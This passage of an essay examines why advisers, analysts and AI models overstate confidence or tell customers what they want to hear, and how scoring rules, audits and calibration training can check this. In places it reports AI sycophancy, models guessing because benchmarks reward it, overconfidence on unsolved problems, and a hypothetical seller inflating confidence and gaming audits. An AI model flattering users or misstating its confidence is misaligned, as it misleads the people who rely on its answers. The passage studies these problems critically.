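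Confidence also discouraged people from checking. When feedback was for sale, 53% of those with an unconfident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. An adviser who exaggerates therefore gains influence and lowers the chance of being caught.

A confident, accurate adviser's credibility rating was 4.41 when people could see the adviser's record and 3.54 when they couldn't, but people followed the advice about equally closely in both cases. A company that sells accurate forecasts might therefore improve its reputation by publishing its scores without getting customers to use the forecasts more.

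The feedback in these experiments was unrealistically clear. A well-calibrated adviser who is 95% sure has about a three in ten million chance of being wrong five times in a row. Real overconfidence is harder to spot. An adviser who claims 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time has about a one in three chance of getting five answers out of five right. Participants also learned about one adviser within seconds, whereas Radzevick and Moore's buyers had to compare four advisers' past results with new confidence figures in every round.

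Exaggeration is more profitable when customers take longer to detect it. Suppose two services charge 100 dollars a month, and 300 customers choose between them. The one that exaggerates attracts two-thirds of the customers, as in the Wake Forest experiments, and after a year customers can tell from the outcomes that it exaggerated. By then it has earned 240,000 dollars, and the honest service has earned 120,000. If every customer then switches to the honest service, it catches up in four months. But if the exaggerating company releases a new model every year and customers treat each one as unproven, they never switch, and the gap keeps growing.

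### Telling customers what they already believe

A seller may slant its reports even if customers don't particularly value confidence. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) shows how this happens when customers can't observe quality directly, using newspapers as the example. A reader who can't check a report judges the newspaper partly by whether the report is plausible, and a report that contradicts the reader's beliefs looks like a mistake. Newspapers that want a reputation for quality therefore slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs.

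In a simplified case, the manufacturer thinks a supplier has a 70% chance of delivering on time and asks an adviser to answer "late" or "on time". Half of all advisers are experts who always know the answer. The other half are ordinary advisers, whose private evidence is right 80% of the time. Each adviser wants the manufacturer to believe that they are an expert.

If everyone is honest, an expert answers "late" 30% of the time. An ordinary adviser does so more often, because some of their warnings are mistakes:

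$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.38.$$

After hearing "late", the manufacturer therefore puts the chance that the adviser is an expert at 0.30/(0.30 + 0.38), or 44%. After hearing "on time", it puts the chance at 0.70/(0.70 + 0.62), or 53%.

When an ordinary adviser's evidence points to a late delivery, the chance of lateness is 0.24/0.38, or 63%, so the honest answer is "late". But if the manufacturer never learns what happened, "on time" gives the adviser a better reputation, 53% instead of 44%. Ordinary advisers will therefore suppress warnings until they warn as often as experts do, 30% of the time. They stop there because the manufacturer can no longer tell from the answer who is an expert. They are then hiding about one warning in five.

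Feedback reverses the adviser's incentive. If the manufacturer always learns the outcome, a wrong answer proves that the adviser is ordinary, and a right one raises the chance that they are an expert to 1/(1 + 0.8), or 56%. The adviser with the worrying evidence now expects a reputation of 35% from answering "late" (63% of 56%) and 20% from answering "on time". If the manufacturer only sometimes learns the outcome before deciding whether to rehire the adviser, honesty is the adviser's better choice when this happens in at least 38% of cases.

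The same example also produces overconfidence if the adviser can state a probability. The honest figure is 63%, but the experts in the example are always certain, so stating 63% would immediately identify the adviser as ordinary. Claiming certainty is better for the adviser's reputation, even when feedback is prompt, because the adviser might turn out to be right. The Weather Channel avoided 50% rain forecasts for a similar reason. Advisers lose this reason to exaggerate when customers understand that a real expert may often answer 60%.

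Gentzkow and Shapiro conclude that competition can reduce bias, whereas Radzevick and Moore found that it made overconfidence worse. The results are compatible because competition provides feedback in Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspaper model, where a rival's report can expose a false one. Radzevick and Moore's advisers, who sold weight estimates, revealed nothing about each other's accuracy and competed on confidence instead.

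Bregolin (2026) notes that the theory also assumes customers update their beliefs about an adviser correctly and buy more advice the more competent they think the adviser is, and cites substantial evidence that people often violate both assumptions. But there is some experimental evidence that reputation helps. In the laboratory markets of *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), buyers chose advisers by reputation, and advisers gave little self-serving advice. When advisers had to disclose their conflicts of interest, however, they began to give biased advice in a form that buyers found hard to detect.

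### Stock analysts with their accuracy on record

Stock analysts are a good test of whether a public record is enough. They work for brokerage houses, firms that trade shares for clients, and they forecast companies' earnings. The companies later announce their actual earnings, so anyone can calculate how accurate each analyst was.

Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed roughly 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. They had no data on pay, so they looked at moves between prestigious houses, such as Goldman Sachs, and less prestigious ones. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones were about 62% more likely to move down.

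Optimism also helped analysts' careers. Among equally accurate analysts, those who often forecast higher earnings than their colleagues were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Hong and Kubik's explanation is that optimistic forecasts help to sell shares, which earns the house trading commissions and investment-banking business. When analysts covered a company whose shares their own house had helped to issue, accuracy did less to protect them from demotion, and optimism did more.

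Accuracy mattered less to analysts' careers during the internet-share boom of 1996–2000 than in the previous decade, and slightly weaker evidence suggests that optimism mattered more. Merrill Lynch hired Henry Blodget, who readily accepted companies' own optimistic projections, after a more sceptical analyst left. Even after the shares Blodget had championed collapsed, the firm assigned him to cover Microsoft, a coveted job.

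Analysts received regular, public feedback, but their employers decided what to do with it, and employers earned money from forecasts that were too high. Investors who lost money on those forecasts had much less influence over analysts' careers. Professional fund managers had some influence through an annual poll in Institutional Investor magazine, and winning it led to high pay. Perceived skill at forecasting earnings was one of the main voting criteria, although analysts also lobbied the voters.

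Analysts without a long record face the pressure that Gentzkow and Shapiro describe. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts, and also over forecasts that departed from the consensus, even when accuracy was the same. New AI forecasters may face a similar problem, since a customer with no record to go on may assume an unusual forecast is wrong.

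Regulation did not remove the incentive to please. The 2003 Global Settlement between American regulators and large investment banks separated research from investment banking. Horton, Serafeim and Wu, in *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, studied analysts who forecast the earnings of banks that might later hire them. For these banks, the analysts' first forecast of the year was relatively optimistic and their last relatively pessimistic, which makes the final target easier to beat. The pattern became stronger after the Settlement, and the researchers found evidence that analysts benefited from forecasting this way.

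Large investors, who have the resources to study analysts' track records, reward something closer to good judgment. According to *Analyst Forecast Consistency*, analysts whose errors are consistent are less likely to be demoted and more likely to be named All Stars. Suppose one analyst's forecasts are always 3 cents too low and another's are 2 cents off, sometimes high and sometimes low. The second has the smaller average error, but the first is more useful because a client can add 3 cents to each forecast and get the exact figure.

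Consistency was a greater advantage where more institutional investors were present, which suggests that these clients were making the correction. Analysts responded by deliberately issuing low forecasts, giving up apparent accuracy to become more consistent. Less expert investors, who take the published number literally, may do worse as a result.

### Hedged and confident answers from AI

Like Sah and colleagues' participants without feedback, chatbot users usually see how sure an answer sounds but don't learn whether it was right. AI companies also pay raters to compare answers, and use their choices to train models. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues examined such ratings and found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. In their experiments, users relied heavily on AI answers whether or not the wording marked them as certain.

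Giving raters the correct answers would help, but choosing a winner in each pair still wouldn't be a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer, and the rater compares an unhedged version of it with a hedged one. The rater sensibly prefers the unhedged version if the answer is right and the hedged version if it is wrong. The unhedged version then wins 60% of the comparisons, so the model does best by always sounding certain.

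Users' trust also depends on features other than stated confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations increased trust even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at judging which answers were right.

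Hedging can help users while making a product less attractive to them. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the AI used first-person hedges, people had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often, and answered more accurately.

More direct evidence suggests that customers return to an AI that confirms their views. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested how 1,604 people reacted to AI responses about personal conflicts. Participants rated flattering responses as higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. These experiments fit Gentzkow and Shapiro's case without feedback, because no later event settles who was right in a quarrel.

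Some of these studies used older models, and newer models may hedge more accurately. People's reactions to hedging probably change more slowly than the models do.

### What one user can learn from repeated use

Users trust an AI less when they find out it was confidently wrong. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues showed people an AI's answers and stated confidence, and had them bet on whether each answer was right. A few confident mistakes damaged people's trust and their betting results, and trust recovered very slowly. Correct answers given with low confidence also reduced trust, in a different way.

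That helps sellers of calibrated advice, at least where users see the outcome right away. It helps less when a seller fixes a badly calibrated model, because customers may keep ignoring the model for some time after it improves.

Overconfidence is the easiest fault for one person to detect. Suppose an AI gives 20 answers that it calls 95% certain, and the user checks them all. A calibrated system would make one mistake on average, while one that is right only 80% of the time would make four. A user who rejects any system that makes four or more mistakes would catch the overconfident one 59% of the time and wrongly reject the calibrated one less than 2% of the time. Smaller errors, such as the 10-point ones in the supplier example, take far more answers to detect.

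Those figures assume that the user checks every answer, but most people check selectively. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, participants who could buy feedback did so for about 13% of photographs when the adviser was confident and 32% when the adviser was unconfident. Suppose a user checks an AI's answers at the same rates, and 10 of 50 confident answers and 15 of 50 hedged answers are wrong. The user will find, on average, about 1.3 of the confident errors and 4.8 of the hedged ones. Hedged answers are 1.5 times as likely to be wrong, but a user who remembers only the mistakes will think the ratio is nearly four.

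Experience in one area can also mislead a user about another. Someone who has checked hundreds of an AI's answers about recipes and spreadsheets still doesn't know whether it is overconfident about how long a boiler will last. A seller could gain from this by keeping the AI's stated confidence accurate on questions that users check daily and exaggerating it on the rest.

Users can correct for selective checking by checking a random sample of answers themselves. Someone who looks up ten of the AI's confident answers each month, chosen at random, will have checked 120 in a year, enough to estimate an error rate of 20% to within about 7 percentage points. This works only when the truth is already available, so it doesn't help with the boiler.

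## Can scoring make an AI's stated confidence in ordinary answers reliable?

Most questions that people ask an AI already have a right answer, such as whether a scan shows a fracture, whether a contract allows early termination or when a bridge opened. Users don't have to wait for an outcome, but checking the AI's answer takes effort. If a model's stated confidence were reliable, they could act on the answers marked 99% and spend their time checking the ones marked 70%.

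An AI's stated confidence in an answer can be scored as a forecast that the answer is correct. An answer given with 80% confidence has a Brier score of 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. The AI gets the best expected score by stating its confidence honestly.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one along with its answer. Some customers can also see the probability a model assigns to each token, but these probabilities apply to wordings rather than claims. A model may split its probability between "5 March" and "March 5", so that neither looks certain even though the date is not in doubt. Asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree gives another estimate, but takes several times as much computation.

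Customers increasingly have to use the stated confidence, because many providers don't reveal the token probabilities. This may not matter much. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared the two methods for models that grade other models' work. On subjective grading tasks, token probabilities worked better with OpenAI's models from before GPT-5, but stated confidence worked better with the GPT-5 generation.

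*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option questions. A model that guessed at random and stated 25% confidence would average a Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro shared the best score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

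The paper calls Opus the best-calibrated model, but a low Brier score also depends on how many answers are right. Opus's stated confidence was too low in all four question categories. A customer who used its numbers to decide what to check would check more than necessary, which is usually a less serious mistake than checking too little.

One category contained questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The better models sensibly stated about 25% confidence, but they picked the right option far more often than that. One person wrote all the options, so perhaps something in them hinted at the answer. The volunteer got only 28% of these questions right, so apparently did not notice any hint.

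### Checking 300 answers out of 100,000

A customer with its own questions can test stated confidence with a sampled audit. Suppose an insurer uses an AI to decide whether its policies cover each of 100,000 claims. An expert needs ten minutes to check a claim, so checking them all would take almost 17,000 hours. The insurer draws 300 claims at random instead, which takes 50 hours of checking, and the experts find nine wrong decisions, or 3%. The usual 95% margin of error is

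$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{300}} \approx 0.019.$$

The error rate for all 100,000 claims is therefore 3%, plus or minus about 2 percentage points. A method that works better for small counts gives a range of 1.6% to 5.6%, or between 1,600 and 5,600 wrong decisions. The total number of claims hardly matters, so 300 checks would give almost the same precision for a million claims. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks.

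An audit this size provides little evidence about rare disasters. If one decision in a thousand would ruin a customer, the sample has only a 26% chance of including any such decision.

The same checks test the AI's confidence. If its stated confidence averaged 99% on the sampled decisions, the experts should have found about three errors. Chance alone would produce nine or more in fewer than one audit in 250, so the insurer can conclude from nine errors that the AI is overconfident.

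Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so the insurer should also compare confidence with accuracy at each level. Suppose the AI gave 90,000 decisions 99% confidence and the other 10,000 decisions 85%, and that 2% of the first group and 12% of the second are wrong. The table compares two ways of using 300 checks.

| Sampling plan | Margin for the 99% group | Margin for the 85% group | Margin for all claims |
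|---|---|---|---|
| 300 from all claims (about 270 and 30) | ±1.7 points | ±11.6 points | ±1.9 points |
| 150 from each group | ±2.2 points | ±5.2 points | ±2.1 points |

Sampling the groups equally more than halves the uncertainty about the doubtful decisions and adds little elsewhere, as long as the insurer weights the results by group size. Neither plan includes enough checks to show whether the AI's 99% should be 98%, a difference of 900 wrong decisions. That would take about 1,500 checks in the 99% group alone.

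The insurer must draw the sample itself, at random. If it checks only the decisions that customers dispute, it will find claims it wrongly refused but hardly any it wrongly paid. It should draw the sample only after the seller has delivered every decision. A seller that knew which claims the experts would check could run those through a slower and more expensive model, and the audit would measure a better service than the insurer normally gets. Each audit needs a fresh sample, because the seller may have trained its model on the last one.

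The experts should decide each claim before they see the AI's decision or its confidence. Otherwise they may look less carefully at answers marked 99%, just as the volunteers who guessed weights from photographs checked confident advisers less often.

### When the experts are wrong, or disagree

Experts also make mistakes. If the AI is wrong about 1% of claims and the experts mistakenly overrule 2% of its correct decisions, they will report an error rate of about 3%, and about two-thirds of those errors will be their own. A larger sample doesn't fix this, just as it doesn't fix wrongly recorded forecast outcomes.

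Published tests can have faulty answer keys too. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites an audit of MMLU, a widely used exam for AI models, which found errors in 6.49% of its questions. A model that knew the right answer 99% of the time would match the faulty key only about 93% of the time, so its stated confidence of 99% would look too high even though it was accurate.

Two experts working separately can show how often expert judgments differ. For example, both might reject the AI's decision on five of the 300 claims, while only one rejects it on another eight. The error rate in the sample would then be between 1.7% and 4.3%, depending on who is right about those eight. A third expert can settle the cases where one of them misread the file.

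Competent experts sometimes read the same clause differently, even after careful study. The insurer could then define a correct decision as one that a randomly chosen expert would make. If six experts in ten would pay a claim, the right confidence in paying it is 60%, and a model that states 99% is overconfident even if the expert chosen agrees with it. This lets the insurer score the model's confidence, but only as a prediction of what experts would decide. An insurer that wants to know what a court would decide needs to include in the test some claims that courts have decided.

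### Why models guess

Customers often prefer "I don't know" to an answer that is 30% likely to be right. Most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. On these tests, a guess that is 30% likely to be right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that nine of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score it below a fair answer that contains invented facts. Some ignorance is unavoidable. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has learned only to predict text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to decline those questions, but developers get higher benchmark scores by teaching it to guess.

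The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* with each question and charge *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *p* is the chance that the model's answer is right, answering beats "I don't know", which scores zero, when

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0, \quad\text{that is, when } p>t.$$

A wrong answer loses 3 points when the threshold is 75% and 9 points when it is 90%. If *t* is the threshold written as a fraction, giving *t* points for "I don't know", one for a right answer and none for a wrong one creates the same incentive.

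Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried to reduce errors by having each model answer twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this lowered all four models' scores. Gemini's share of right answers fell from 71% to 61%, although its share of wrong ones fell from about 28% to 9%. When the question stated that a wrong answer would lose a point, answering twice raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and raised the other three models' scores too.

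Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, even though the instructions specified exactly when to decline. A model that declined every question would have scored higher. This is fairly direct evidence of overconfidence, though newer models have since replaced all four.

### Tests that charge for wrong answers

Some benchmarks now penalise errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and doesn't penalise refusals. In November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

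Scores have risen a lot in a year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. Artificial Analysis later recorded a score of 44 for GPT-6 Astra on that older set of questions.

Fable 5.1 had the highest share of right answers, 68%, and must have been wrong on about 22% of questions. Carbon's published figures imply it was right on about 59%, wrong on only 5%, and declined or partly answered the rest. Which is better depends on how much a wrong answer harms the customer.

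| Points lost per wrong answer | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 4 | 40 | −20 |

Fable leads only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. The last row uses the penalty in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests products that answer questions from a company's documents. At 4 points per error, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 80%. The sellers do not know the penalty beforehand, so the test measures how their products behave for ordinary customers, who rarely state a threshold. Kalai and his co-authors prefer to announce the penalty, which shows whether a model can adjust its caution when asked.

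A newer model can be less cautious than its predecessor. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5, gives more right and more wrong answers, and has a slightly lower net score.

Penalties affect developers only if the scores matter to them. Artificial Analysis has added its benchmark to the main index it uses to rank models. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the same revision dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know". But *The Missing "I Don't Know"* examined four other sets of results in September 2026 and found that none rewarded a model for declining to answer. Penalties have a stronger effect when developers also train on a benchmark's questions, because the model then learns directly from the marking scheme.

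### Training a model on scored outcomes

Developers can also use a proper score in training, but this requires many questions with known answers. Checking 50,000 of the insurer's claims at ten minutes each would take an expert about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work. Developers can get outcomes from news reports with much less work.

For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues started with about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. One AI model wrote up to three questions about the event each article reported, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a given date. A second model discarded unclear questions and removed wording that gave the answer away. The remaining 52,183 questions cost about $2,200 to produce. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on these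 and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

For each question, the model gives an answer and a confidence *q*. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one loses *q*², which is the Brier score adapted to free answers. The researchers added one more point for being right. If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is

$$p + p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The confidence appears only in the last term, so the model scores best on average by stating *q* = *p*. The extra point doesn't change this, but it makes the model attempt more questions. With the Brier part alone, a guess with a 10% chance of being right, honestly stated as 10%, scores 0.01 on average, and the trained model answered "Unknown" to about 40% of the questions in a trial set. With the extra point, the same guess scores 0.11, and "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Rewarding right answers alone inflated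 the model's confidence so much that it would have scored better by always stating 0%.

The Brier part is also a rescaled average of the threshold rule over every threshold from 0% to 100%, using the version that gives *t* points for "I don't know." A model trained this way should suit both cautious and bold customers, who can each ignore answers with stated confidence below their own threshold.

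The researchers tested the trained model on 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, taken from news outlets they had not used in training. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model about fifteen times its size, but several larger models answered more questions correctly.

A weak point is the grader, a small model that judges during training whether each answer matches the recorded one. Manual checks found it right at least 95% of the time. Like misrecorded outcomes in forecasting, its mistakes reward a model for slightly understating its confidence in its surest answers, the ones an insurer would most like to leave unchecked. If the grader marked 5% of answers wrongly in each direction, a model that was 99% sure would score best by stating 94%.

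### Does calibration learned on news carry over?

Chandak and colleagues also tested the model on three benchmarks unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA (obscure facts), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), and MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects). After training, the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy better on all three, without access to news articles. This is good evidence that a model can learn from forecasts how confident to be about facts.

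Other results in the paper suggest that the skill doesn't transfer fully between question formats. In a smaller experiment, training on free-answer questions raised the score on such questions from −0.009 to 0.086 (here higher is better) but didn't improve yes-or-no forecasts on Metaculus. Training on yes-or-no questions improved yes-or-no forecasts but raised the free-answer score only to 0.004. Both sets of training questions were about real-world events, so a change in format was enough to lose most of the benefit.

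The trained model also became worse at giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%. Violations of this rule grew by 46% on one measure and 37% on another. Consistency improved overall, but the detailed results show gains of 15% and 4%, not the 44% and 19% reported in the main text.

All three benchmarks have answer keys, so nobody can run the same test on a diagnosis that no further examination will settle, or on a clause that no court will ever interpret. The model's confidence might still be reliable there, because it improved on unfamiliar subjects and so may have learned general signs that it doesn't know an answer. But training taught it how often its guesses are right on questions that already had written answers, and its guesses about unsettled questions may be right much less often.

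An audit can check some answers that would otherwise go unchecked. A biopsy may settle a doubtful diagnosis, and a panel of senior lawyers can rule on a sample of clauses. Where even an expensive check is impossible, the nearest substitute is to record a model's confidence on questions that nobody can answer yet and wait until some of them can be answered.

### One hundred open conjectures

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, did this for mathematics. On 12 August 2026 they had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unproved conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved shapes. They asked it to choose problems it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and it gave each one a probability. Half were obscure and half moderately well known. The same family of models then worked on all 100 until 1 September,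 with web search and computing tools.

The researchers left 13 problems out of the main analysis. Eight had solutions before the forecasts, including two that the model had solved while making the list. Three were not clear true-or-false statements. The model answered the last two correctly as written, but only because the wording omitted a condition from the original conjecture.

The model solved nine of the remaining 87 problems, or 10.3%, and the researchers confirmed the proofs with the proof checker Lean. Its average stated chance was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by saying 50% every time.

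| Stated chance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model often rated a problem highly because it had found a way to reduce the problem to a simpler one, which it then could not solve. The problem it rated at 90% reduced to a set of inequalities that it never proved.

Nine successes are enough to show that the model was overconfident. The 95% range for its success rate is 5.5% to 18.5%, and even the top of that range is less than a third of what the model claimed. The range assumes independent problems, which these were not, but dependence could hardly explain a gap this large. The model chose the problems it was most confident about, but that doesn't explain the gap either, because a calibrated forecaster's 60% events should happen about 60% of the time whatever confidence threshold it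 uses to select them. Because of this selection, the study provides no evidence about problems the model would have rated below 50%.

Nine successes are too few to show that the ratings put the problems in a useful order. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher rating 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But one argument settled two of the nine problems and another settled three, so there were only about six separate successes. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for related problems, the range for the 71% figure was 41% to 91%. Four of the nine successes were among the 17 problems rated 75% or higher, but even if the problems were independent, chance alone would put at least four there about 7% of the time.

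The researchers also did not record how much effort the model spent on each problem. If it worked longer on the problems it had rated highly, its ratings would look more informative than they were. A mathematician could still reasonably start with the problems rated above 80%, but might expect to solve perhaps a third of them.

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on the multiple-choice test, where the answers were known, whereas ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was far too confident about problems that nobody had solved. The models differ, but a good calibration record on benchmark questions would have been a poor guide to confidence on unsolved problems.

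Overconfidence is also unusually easy to discover in mathematics, because a computer can confirm a proof and a failed attempt leaves the problem unsolved. If a model were equally overconfident about legal readings that never reach a court, its users would have no way to find out that the readings it gave a 62% chance of being right were right only 10% of the time.

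## What does a good record say about questions that resolve in decades or never?

Khaitan and colleagues learned within three weeks that ChatGPT was too confident about open conjectures. Many forecasts that people would pay for take much longer to resolve, such as whether a coastal factory will flood by 2050. Some never resolve, such as whether a rejected supplier would have delivered on time. Buyers have to rely on the forecaster's record on other questions, which are usually shorter-term and often of a different kind.

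### Forecasts that resolved after 25 years

Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes a search through old forecasts made at least ten years ahead. The funder wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts about its own grants, but found little it could use. Many forecasts were too vague to score, such as a 1964 prediction of "reliable" weather forecasts by 1988. Few came with the probabilities needed to check calibration.

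Open Philanthropy also paid for a study of more than 400 old forecasts, but it treated them all as predictions of when something would first happen. In 1978, for example, somebody forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15–64 would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was fairly close, at 58.5%, but the study marked the forecast wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has written that experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast five years ahead. Open Philanthropy checked the scores in Tetlock's 2005 book and found a smaller decline. Experts' forecasts for the next year or two accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes, and their longer-term forecasts, mostly for three to five years ahead, about 13%. The decline is small partly because the short-term forecasts weren't very good either.

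Tetlock also collected some forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored them after the last ones resolved in 2022. Both groups judged which countries would openly become nuclear powers. The 1997 group also judged which countries would have their borders change or lose territory to a secession. The table gives Brier scores. The baseline is the score from always forecasting the rate at which such changes turned out to happen, which is known only in hindsight.

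| Years ahead | Nuclear: baseline | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Borders: baseline | Borders: specialists | Borders: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' forecasts had about half less error than the baseline, while other forecasters' had about a fifth less. On borders, specialists did no better than other forecasters, and both had only about an eighth less error than the baseline. So some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee it.

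The nuclear result depends on three events: weapons tests by India and then Pakistan in 1998, and by North Korea in 2006. The paper's significance tests treat every combination of country and period as separate evidence, so they make the specialists' lead look more certain than it is. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

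They also asked about nuclear war, where a quiet period reveals little about the true risk. In 1997 the specialists gave it an average 5% chance within ten years, and the others gave it 13%. No war followed, so the specialists scored better. But even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of 25 years without a war. Had a war broken out before 2007, the specialists' average score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. The two groups gave almost the same answers for the next 50 years (29% and 30%) and 100 years (40% and 42%), so knowing which group had the better record would barely change a buyer's estimate.

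A forecaster who always predicts no change has a similar advantage. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a pandemic with a 2% chance each year. Until the pandemic arrives, someone who correctly says 2% every year scores slightly worse than someone who says 0%. In a 25-year test, there is a 60% chance that no pandemic occurs and the worse forecaster wins.

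### Will the trend continue?

The same essay suggests that short-term forecasting may teach habits that hurt long-term forecasts. For example, "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for next month's questions, and forecasters who follow it rise in the rankings.

This may be part of the reason that leading forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. (These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize.) AI had solved one by November. One such surprise proves little, but the errors have tended to run in the same direction. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress.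 Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

Some forecasters have instead overestimated the pace of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, graded their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Their scenario was still a better guide to 2025 than a forecast of little change, and neither author needed an outstanding record on geopolitical questions to write it. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, warns that success in forecasting AI doesn't imply success on other subjects either. People who foresaw AI's technical progress did so largely by extending trend lines, and their record on politics and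 culture is much worse.

AI forecasters can also trust a trend too much. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had about 30 models forecast a range of possible values for quantities that grow faster and faster until something stops them, such as Covid cases, or house prices before the 2008 crash. In a simulated strategy game, models with greater general ability tended to forecast more accurately 30 turns ahead (a correlation of +0.67 between ability and accuracy) but less accurately 210 turns ahead (−0.42).

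The more capable models raised the top of their ranges to follow the growth, so the top was far too high when growth stopped. For a series covering Brazil's hyperinflation in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could end the inflation, but its central estimate was about seven million times too high.

The same pattern appeared in 1,339 records of American measles seasons, which the researchers did not select for dramatic endings. It did not appear for influenza, whose outbreaks grow less explosively. Telling the models what the numbers represented removed the problem for Covid but not for hyperinflation.

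Yes-or-no scoring hid the problem. When Merrill and colleagues scored the models' game forecasts on whether a quantity would pass a threshold, the more capable models came out ahead again. The Brier score counts a wrong answer the same whether the forecast was slightly or far too high. A pension fund that picked its model from a leaderboard of short-term yes-or-no questions could therefore choose one that is worse than its rivals at forecasting the long-term ranges it needs.

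### Conditional and causal forecasts

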